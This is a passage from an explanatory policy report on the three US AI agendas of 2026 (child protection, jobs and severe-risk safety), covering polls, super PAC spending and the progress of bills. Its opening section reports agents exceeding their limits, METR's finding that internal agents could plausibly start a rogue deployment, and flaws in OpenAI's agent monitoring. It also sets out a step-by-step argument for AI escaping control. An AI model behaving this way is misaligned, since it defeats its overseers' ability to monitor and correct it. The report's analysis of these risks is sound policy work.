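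The search suggests that severe incidents are very rare, but it does not give a reliable rate. Most transcripts involved no opportunity to attack anyone, and an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four.

METR has also studied what agents might do inside AI companies, examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. It concluded that agents there "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). No one has reported such a deployment. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later found flaws in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working systems.

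### More software flaws, and more attacks on them

AI can also cause severe harm by obeying someone who wants to do damage. Software flaws are the easiest part of this risk to count. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026).

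Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. That share has hardly changed, but if it holds while the total grows, attackers will exploit more flaws. At 1.4%, 50,000 recorded flaws would mean 700 exploited ones, and 100,000 would mean 1,400. Attackers may also exploit some of the newest flaws later.

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Maintainers, many of them volunteers, need time to check each report. If AI also learns to write reliable fixes, defenders could gain the advantage, because one fix can protect everyone who installs it. Until then, attackers have a growing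 list of unfixed flaws to exploit.

### From capable models to catastrophe

The argument that AI could escape human control has several steps, and the evidence becomes weaker as it proceeds.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI does more and more of the work of building AI | METR's findings at Anthropic, many of them redacted |
| Progress compounds until models far surpass people | About a year of faster progress at one company, and extrapolation |
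| Some of these models pursue goals their developers did not intend | Agents have exceeded their limits, but none is known to have followed a lasting plan of its own |
| Developers fail to notice or correct this | Flaws in monitoring and late discoveries, though people contained the known incidents |
| The models defeat efforts to stop them and cause a catastrophe | **Least evidence:** no incident has come close |

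*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) supports the first two steps with a rough calculation. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic report. Models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find better methods. If the two had contributed equally and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

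Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If computing power and labor matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so tripling the pace of improvement would take nine times as much labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the staff's informal estimate of 12 times. If better models make researchers even more productive, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. Simple extrapolation would then predict superintelligence within a year.

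The calculation depends on how much labor and computing power each contribute, which no one outside the companies can check. The staff's estimate is weak evidence because people may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, though today's models are far better.

Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than Cotra's calculation implies. He writes that METR saw no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, and he thinks self-improvement this fast would probably kill everyone. The first claim is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The second depends on the last three steps in the table, and a measurement of research speed does not test those steps.

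The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to adopt new technology and are especially careful where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish ability from power, arguing that a highly capable model can do little damage if people restrict its access, monitor it and can shut it down. They think people are unlikely to give an AI control over something critical before it has proved reliable in less important work. They regard catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI that pursues harmful goals of its own, as a speculative risk.

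The events of 2026 support parts of this view. Models still struggle with messy work, as Naam's comparison suggests, and people stopped the known incidents before they caused great harm. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

But some of the same events count against it. Companies gave agents internet access and long unsupervised tasks before there was evidence that the agents would respect limits. The argument for catastrophe also begins with AI companies using AI for their own research, and slow adoption elsewhere in the economy provides little protection if they do this quickly. An AI developer can start using a new model the day it finishes training, without waiting years for proof of safety as a hospital might.

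The disagreement is therefore mostly about the second and last steps. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the next decade if progress slows when AI runs out of easily checked tasks. But if AI learns to do all of AI research, institutions may have too little time to respond in the way Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

### How can lawmakers weigh a disaster that has not happened?

Congress usually regulates a danger after it has hurt people. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans, it passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. The child-protection and jobs bills follow the same pattern.

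Governments sometimes act against disasters that have never happened in modern times. In 2005, for example, Congress told NASA to find most of the large asteroids that pass near Earth. Astronomers can use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often such asteroids hit the planet. Engineers can estimate the chance of a nuclear accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. No comparable record exists for AI, and the models change every few months.

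One way to judge a safety law is to compare its cost with the expected loss it would prevent, much as the FRONTIER Act would have evaluators weigh a model's benefits against its risk. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a law costing $50 billion over ten years would reduce the chance of one in that time by a tenth. If the chance without the law were above 5%, the expected loss would be more than $500 billion, and the law would prevent more than $50 billion of it, which exceeds the law's cost.

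A lawmaker might estimate that chance using the five steps in the table. If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3%. The law would then save $30 billion on average, so it would not be worth $50 billion. If each step had an 80% chance, the chance of all five would be about 33% and the law would save $330 billion. A lawmaker cannot tell from the evidence whether 50% or 80% is closer to the truth for any step after the first, and some of the chances could be far below 50%.

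Experts also disagree about the risk. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a 2022 tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which participants estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 12% among AI specialists and about 2% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Months of discussion did little to narrow the difference.

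Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They prefer measures that would be useful whether the danger is large or small, such as better defenses against hacking. Supporters of stricter rules reply that a lawmaker who rejects a safety law is also betting that the risk is low, even without naming a probability. But under expected-loss reasoning, if the possible loss is human extinction, almost any probability above zero could justify almost any measure, including rules that do more harm than good.

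The uncertainty matters less for rules that impose a light burden. Even a small chance of disaster is enough to justify a requirement to report incidents. Under such a requirement, Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach sooner, and researchers could better estimate how often agents misbehave. A long pause in development could be far more burdensome, so the case for one depends much more on the last steps of the argument.

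## Which of the three do voters and campaign donors put first?

Most Americans support all three agendas, and which one they put first depends on how pollsters ask the question. Far fewer say AI decided their vote. Voters gave a clearer verdict in the 2026 elections on data centers, which belong to none of the three agendas. The largest donors fought mainly over how strictly to regulate AI developers.

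### Human control, jobs and children

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that Democrats and Republicans answered both questions similarly.

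The poll's margin of error is 2.9 percentage points for results near 50% and about 2.3 points for results near 80%, so the true share for either priority could be between about 78% and 82%. One priority would have to lead the other by roughly 3 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even a larger sample would not show which one people put first, because they could rate every priority highly. If 80% rated human control highly and 80% rated workers highly, at least 60% rated both highly, and the pollsters did not ask them which mattered more.

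The AP's article covers six priorities: human control, workers, the environment, economic growth, innovation and competition with China. None of them concerns children, so these results don't show whether child protection ranks above or below the other two agendas.

The center-left think tank Third Way and the Democratic polling firm GBAO asked about children in a July 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker 2026) reports the three proposals that voters supported most strongly.

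| Proposal | Strong support | Total support |
|---|---|---|
| Protect victims of scams, deepfakes and other harmful AI-made content | 74% | 89% |
| Set safety standards for chatbots that children use | 70% | 83% |
| Set safety standards for the most powerful AI models | 58% | 84% |

Proposals on children's chatbots and on frontier models had equal total support, but those on children's chatbots led by 12 points in strong support, far more than chance would explain in a sample of this size. Voters worried most about children and teenagers becoming victims of online predators, even more than about the rising cost of living. The pace of AI development ranked in the bottom half of their concerns.

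Those rankings do not necessarily mean support for the bills. A parent who fears predators may be thinking of strangers on social media, not chatbots. In addition, 52% of voters said parents should be primarily responsible for keeping children safe online, compared with 37% who wanted the government to set basic standards. A voter who holds parents primarily responsible could oppose the GUARD Act because its ban has no exception for parental approval.

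Whittaker gives no result on job losses. Pollsters who ask about them find wide concern, though people worry more about jobs in general than about their own. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, while 30% feared that it would make their own job obsolete, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete* (2026). Quinnipiac University (2026) also reported that 64% thought AI would do more harm than good in education, a subject closer to children, up from 54% a year earlier.

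Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic firm, surveyed 6,594 people online in March. It found that 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, and 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year. When the question did not mention AI, only 52% were concerned about losing a job within a year, even though that question covered losses from any cause, including AI. Naming AI therefore seems to make people more worried, which is a reason to be careful with any poll about AI alone.

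Some pollsters have asked people to choose between worries about AI. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right technology think tank, reports that voters asked which worries them more lean toward AI disrupting the economy over AI escaping human control. Among these polls, its question comes closest to comparing the jobs and safety agendas directly, though "disruption in the economy" could also mean higher prices or a stock market crash.

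Job loss (21%) ranked behind higher electricity costs (29%) and blackouts (24%) in a Politico poll about people's biggest concern, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*.

None of these polls made voters choose among children, jobs and severe risk in a single question. The results suggest that child protection has the most intense support and that jobs worry people somewhat more than loss of control, but they come from different questions put to different samples.

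### How wording changes support for slowing AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares the wording of five national polls. Each news organization or university in the table sponsored its own poll, some with the polling firm YouGov.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Sept. 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 77% |
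| The Economist/YouGov | Oct. 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
| AP-NORC | Sept. 24–28 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Fox News | Jan. 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | Sept. 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow AI research and development | 55% |

Quinnipiac and CBS asked similar questions about a week apart, but their results differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac asked about a pause only on "powerful AI systems", until their safety had been evaluated. CBS asked about the speed of all AI research and development and gave no reason to slow it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop altogether, compared with 12% in the CBS poll. Part of the difference may come from the samples or survey methods, but people probably find it easier to support a safety check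 than an open-ended slowdown.

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter rules for AI, asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority*, shows that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. They also preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The wording favored the standards, because it mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while it described no regulation as placing all responsibility on users. Supporters of the White House's voluntary approach would also describe that approach differently than the poll did.

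Few voters chose a ban over mandatory standards, but many oppose building superintelligence. In a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Some of those voters may see strict standards as a way to stop companies from building it.

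The word "safety" can also cover more than one agenda. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters online on September 15 and 16, and its published results list no sponsor. In that poll, 76% prioritized safety and 12% innovation. Those who chose safety might have been thinking of a child using a chatbot, or of an AI attacking a hospital's computers.

### Support and salience

People can support a policy without basing their vote on it. In most polls that made voters compare AI with other issues, AI had low salience, meaning that it weighed little in their vote. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll that asked 1,502 registered voters about 13 issues, and AI came last. The organization that commissioned the poll was founded by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who campaigns for AI safety, so it had no obvious reason to make AI seem unimportant.

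Polls closer to the election gave similar results. In October, 3% of voters told NBC News that AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country. After the vote, the Republican firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their choice, and AI came last, at 1%, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, voters placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

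In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). That share can be much higher than the 3% in NBC's October poll because voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues major factors, while the October question allowed only one answer. A voter who cared most about prices, then health care, then AI might be counted in the 56% but not in the 3%.

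The exit poll may also have been more about data centers than about AI. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both describe the question as one about "AI data centers", and the CBS article adds that data centers were not the most crucial issue. If that was the wording, a voter angry about an electricity bill could have answered yes without having any opinion on chatbots, layoffs or loss of control.

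According to the newsletter Transformer, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026). In Transformer's weekly briefing after the election, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggest that AI had an indirect effect, by touching on matters that did determine votes, including the economy, corruption and a sense that the government serves the wealthy.

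Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard something similar from voters. "They weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI," he said in a discussion that Mills reports. They felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control. Voters like these may not separate job losses from dangerous AI models the way bills in Congress do.

Elected officials risk less by ignoring public opinion on an issue when few voters base their choice on it. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House district and 1% of them choose a candidate because of AI. If those 3,000 voters split two to one, the favored candidate gains a net 1,000 votes, which would matter only in a very close race. The jobs agenda may have an advantage because it can draw on broader worries about the economy. In a March 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned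 about AI, compared with 73% about unemployment and 86% about inflation.

### The votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The side opposed to development won all but one. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. It would also have covered other kinds of development, so the vote was not simply an endorsement of data centers.

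These places were not a random sample of the country, because a town is most likely to vote on data centers if a company wants to build one there and residents have already organized against it. But in a May 2026 Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans also opposed an AI data center in their own community. CBS News reports that most Republicans in the exit poll opposed one too, although they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

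Opponents of data centers cite electricity bills, water use and damage to the environment. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, thinks broader anxiety about AI also affects how people see the buildings. In focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, some participants called data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". A vote against a data center can therefore express fear of job losses or distrust of technology companies, but it directly restricts only the building and places no requirements on chatbots or models.

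Data centers were not a top national priority either, despite strong opposition to them. In Third Way's July poll, 65% supported pausing their construction until AI rules were in place, but this was among the three least popular policies tested. Concern about data centers ranked below concern about scams, misuse of data and online predators.

The issue of AI data centers probably helped Democrats, though it is unclear by how much. In a Hart Research exit poll, they had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Climate Power, an advocacy group that published the result, has an interest in showing that opposition to data centers wins elections. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans all campaigned for tough limits on data centers (PBS News, *Opposition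 to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The parties were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. It also found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. To judge whether boosting AI hurt them, one would need to know how many boosters won in similar districts.

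### Who gave the money

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on federal elections by November 6, 2026, according to Transformer's count of official filings. Super PACs are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their advertising with candidates. Gage attributes $27.9 million of the total to groups that favor light regulation and $44.4 million to groups that favor stricter rules. The count covers only spending on messages urging voters to elect or defeat a candidate, so it omits overhead and general advertising about AI.

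| Network or group | Main backers | What they want | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million | One federal law that overrides state AI laws | Lost the three competitive races it chose; won safe seats and one Florida race |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit; Anthropic's chief executive and researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Democrats won; Republicans mostly lost |
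| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees; unions of teachers and professors | To make AI companies' money "politically toxic" | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Democratic campaign veteran Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy | To make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry | All six targets lost |

The two networks with the largest donors disagree mainly over the safety agenda and preemption. Their donors also have a financial interest in the outcome. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies, and Anthropic would have to follow any rules for frontier developers but could benefit if the rules burdened its competitors more. Donors' priorities are therefore a poor guide to voters'. In Third Way's poll, only 37% of respondents supported eliminating state laws that slow innovation, a policy close to Leading the Future's main goal.

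The $72.3 million is hard to divide among children, jobs and safety because federal filings list the candidate each payment supported or opposed, but not the subject of the advertisement. A group can also campaign on something other than its donors' main concern. For example, Public First's arm for Democratic candidates is called Jobs and Democracy, although its backers worry most about catastrophic risk.

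The election's best-known ads used data centers to make a point about prices and corruption. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and ran ads presenting her as President Trump's puppet, more interested in promoting his data center than in lowering living costs. Graham lost, despite support from Leading the Future's network worth $3.2 million according to federal filings, or $4.8 million according to press reports.

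Other candidates did not clearly gain from campaigning on data centers. Democrats who featured them in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not, according to Reason, which attributes this to Republicans having also turned against data centers, leaving less contrast between the parties. Candidates who were already behind may also have been more willing to try a new message.

### Did the money win the races?

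The groups that favor stricter rules had the better election record. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that their opponents struggled to turn spending into victories. But Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so many of the Republicans whom the pro-regulation groups opposed would have lost anyway.

By Gage's count, all 11 targets of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together lost. That count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, a sponsor of the CHAT Act 2.0 on children's chatbots, twice because both groups opposed him, so there were ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine had an independent 90% chance of losing regardless of what the groups spent, all nine would lose about 39% of the time, and more often if a national wave hurt them all. The groups also chose their targets, and a group that wants a reputation for winning has reason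 to pick vulnerable candidates.

Public First backed candidates from both parties, so its results separate the effect of money from that of party a little better. The four Democrats whom Gage names all won: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Of the five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If the network's money or its position on AI had been decisive, its Republicans should have done better. In one Florida race, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat a Republican backed by Public First.

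Earlier research also gives reason to doubt that the spending decided many races in November. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed dozens of field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate people choose in general elections. Advertising can matter more in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels.

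The most expensive fight over AI was the primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where rival camps spent $27 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The Leading the Future network attacked Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher in June. But Lasher had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act on frontier models and supports a moratorium on data centers (Axios, 2026, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*), so the network defeated Bores without electing an opponent of AI regulation.

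The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin is an ally of Bores, and candidates often gain support during a campaign anyway. To measure the effect of the spending, researchers would need to compare this race with a similar one in which the network spent nothing.

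## How far has each agenda got, and why have the results differed?

Child protection has got furthest in Congress. One bill on sexual images is law, and three others have passed at least one chamber. No committee is known to have approved any of the main jobs or safety bills. The table shows the furthest step each bill is known to have reached by early December 2026.

| Agenda | Bill | Furthest known step |
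|---|---|---|
| Child protection | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Became law in May 2025 |
| Child protection | KIDS Act | Passed the House in June 2026 |
| Child protection | DEFIANCE Act | Passed the Senate in January 2026 |
| Child protection | COPPA 2.0, on children's privacy | Passed the Senate in March 2026; the House passed its own version inside the KIDS Act |
| Child protection | GUARD Act | Cleared committee in April 2026; on the Senate calendar since May |
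| Child protection | Kids Online Safety Act (Senate version); CHATBOT Act | Cleared committee in August 2026 |
| Child protection | SAFE KIDS Act; CHAT Act 2.0; AI LEAD Act | Introduced |
| Jobs | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act; PREPARE Act; Workforce Transparency Act; AI Workforce Training Act | Introduced |
| Jobs | AI Tax and Work Protection Act; American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Introduced |
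| Safety | AI Risk Evaluation Act; FRONTIER Act; Secure AI Development Act; Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced |
| Safety | AI Risk Management and Security Act | Introduced; Cruz blocked a request to pass it in September 2026 |
| Safety | Draft by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Unpublished |

At the start of August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act protects adults as well as children, and Congress has not yet enacted any rule on how companion chatbots treat minors.

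Children's bills have often passed one chamber without becoming law. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) by 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House did not pass it. The Senate also passed the DEFIANCE Act that year and again in January 2026, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November, according to Mollenkamp. Both chambers have passed a version of COPPA 2.0 in this Congress but have not agreed on one text. Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation, records no Senate vote on the GUARD Act since it reached the calendar on May 11.

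The jobs agenda has produced many bills, but they have made little progress. In December 2025 alone, senators introduced the PREPARE Act and the Workforce of the Future Act, which would fund technology education and training for workers in the industries AI affects most. The House has passed a bill that directs a federal standards agency to develop AI resources for small businesses, according to Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill*. That bill would help companies adopt AI but would not help people whose work AI takes over.

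Warner asked the Senate to pass his safety bill only five days after introducing it, which left almost no time for a committee to examine it, so the bill was less far along than it looks. Cruz could block it alone, so his objection doesn't tell us how many senators supported it. He also blocked Blackburn's deepfake bill the next day, so he wasn't objecting only to safety measures. The DEFIANCE Act had passed by unanimous consent in January because no senator objected.

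Some safety measures have advanced further as parts of other bills. Warner says the Senate Intelligence Committee twice approved requirements that security agencies plan for advanced AI, and that the president's allies then removed them. Thune and Klobuchar got an earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the last Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The defense bill for fiscal 2026 requires intelligence agencies to track the safety and performance of the AI they use (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). It covers the government's own use of AI and does not limit what developers can release.

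### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

Much of the fighting in Congress has been over preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, without facing a filibuster. Everything in such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz made the ban a condition of federal funding. Under his version, only states that accepted the ban could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

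Democrats and hardline Republicans opposed the ban. Blackburn, one of the first Republicans to oppose it, reached a deal with Cruz on the last weekend of June, as Nguyen reported for The Verge. The deal would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, which matter to musicians in her state of Tennessee.

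The exemption protected a children's law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A chatbot company could have argued that age checks or a ban on companions for minors was such a burden, and a state would have had to win that argument in court. Children's advocates objected, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day. She said the language could let technology companies keep exploiting children, and that Congress should pass KOSA before it blocked the states. She then joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the ban (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025.

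That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. The proposal had lost nearly all its support before the vote, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Senators who favored preemption had little reason to vote for a provision that was about to fail. Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* concludes from the vote that the Senate has no appetite for a blanket override of state laws. The count from a few days earlier would be better evidence of what senators wanted. It was close, and Cruz thought he had the votes for a five-year ban.

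### The defense bill and the executive order

By September 2025 Cruz was promising to revive the ban, according to Biometric Update. In November, President Trump urged Congress to put a federal AI standard in the annual defense bill or pass one separately. Congress did neither, and the fiscal 2026 defense bill became law without preemption. Fisher Phillips counts this as the second failed attempt in six months. Meanwhile, the super PAC Leading the Future, whose donors include AI investors, was spending $10 million on advertising and lobbying for a uniform national policy.

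On December 11, 2025, a week before the defense bill became law, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department and other agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. It also tells agencies to consider withholding some federal grants from states that have them. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. The government has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law, and Congress has passed few laws on AI. The threat to grants could still discourage a state that depends on the money.

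David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, said the administration would not target state laws that protect children online, as Lau and colleagues report. The order itself bars officials from asking Congress to override state child-safety laws, but not from challenging those laws in court. Neither Sacks's assurance nor the order's bar covers state laws on frontier models or on AI in the workplace. This was the first time the White House had formally separated children's laws from the other two agendas, and it has done so ever since.

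Republican and Democratic officials criticized the order. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said it "can't block states" and that Florida would keep regulating AI. In 2026 Senator Schatz and a group of other senators introduced a bill to repeal the order, according to his office.

### Pairing preemption with children's bills

After two defeats, supporters of preemption looked for a bill popular enough to help it pass. In March 2026 the White House tried to combine a national framework that would override state laws with a set of children's bills, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Route Fifty's *GOP policy leads highlight child safety as key step in national AI* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reported that administration officials and Republican lawmakers were considering whether they could attach the ban on state laws to an existing children's bill.

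Tony Samp, who heads AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, doubted that this would work. He told Route Fifty that a large package becomes harder to pass as everyone adds to it, especially if it includes the ban. Voting for preemption would do some senators more political harm than voting against one children's bill, because they could support another instead.

Preemption had already divided House members over children's bills. In December 2025 a subcommittee of the Energy and Commerce Committee approved 18 of these bills. Sixteen passed by voice vote, which members use when no one expects a close result. The House versions of KOSA and COPPA 2.0 passed by 13 to 10 and 14 to 10. Many Democrats opposed these two because they would have overridden stronger state laws. In March 2026 the full committee approved a combined package, the KIDS Act, along party lines.

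In June the committee's Republican chair and senior Democrat agreed on a new text. It let states protect children more strictly than federal law does and left out any override of state AI laws. The House passed it by 267 to 117, according to Politico's *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026). That was 11 votes more than the 256 needed under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. Other parts of the text changed too, but the sequence suggests that the parties disagreed much more about overriding state laws than about protecting children.

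Republicans may have expected something in return. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*, writes that the committee reached its compromise expecting White House support, "possibly in exchange for future support of preemptive AI legislation". No one has published such an agreement, and nothing has yet resulted from one, so the guess is hard to check.

The softer text still did not satisfy everyone who wanted to protect state laws. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York voted no in June and said a warning from 45 state attorneys general had weighed heavily in her decision. They had warned in May, in response to the earlier version, that the KIDS Act could limit their power to enforce stronger rules.

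### Why the House and Senate could not agree

Blackburn was now trying to pass KOSA and preemption together, though a year earlier she had said that Congress should protect children before it blocked state AI laws. Her package combined the Senate's version of KOSA with a bill on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses and a federal override of some state AI laws.

She and Cruz took it to Trump on July 20, 2026, but he did not endorse it. According to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026), Cruz was at first wary of its chances but later reportedly agreed to back it. The House and Senate then had 33 shared working days left in the year. On August 5, the Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously, but as Hagen noted, the House had already passed a different bill.

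Two disagreements made a compromise difficult. The Senate's sponsors insist on a duty of care for online platforms, which House Republicans left out of the KIDS Act. Many Senate Republicans also want to override state AI laws, a provision House Democrats had just kept out of the bill. A bill with both provisions might pass the Senate but lose votes from both parties in the House. Cantwell and Blumenthal thought the House bill was worse than nothing and urged members to reject it. Cantwell warned that if "bad legislation with a good title" passed, Congress might feel it had dealt with the subject.

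The safety bills ran into the same dispute. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call reports that this has made it unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats because California, New York and Illinois would lose rules they already have. Supporters can reply that the federal rules would cover developers in all 50 states, and that the three-year limit gives Congress a deadline to improve on them. Cantwell opposes any override if the federal standard is too weak.

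The draft by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune would also override state AI laws, as Stan reported. In early September it was the safety bill most likely to advance in 2026, but its negotiators disagreed about how far it should go (Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). According to Semafor, Cruz had described the bill as addressing catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". That description leaves out loss of control over AI, the risk that most worries many supporters of the safety agenda. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

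As the Senate began its last week before the election, the only AI measure it could plausibly pass was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Electricity costs are not part of any of the three agendas.

### What the current defense bill carries

By mid-October, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a defense bill for fiscal 2027, as Cooper and Burke (2026) explain in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The manager's amendment in the Senate, a bundle of changes that the bill's leaders put together, includes at least one child-protection measure, Hawley and Durbin's bill to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms.

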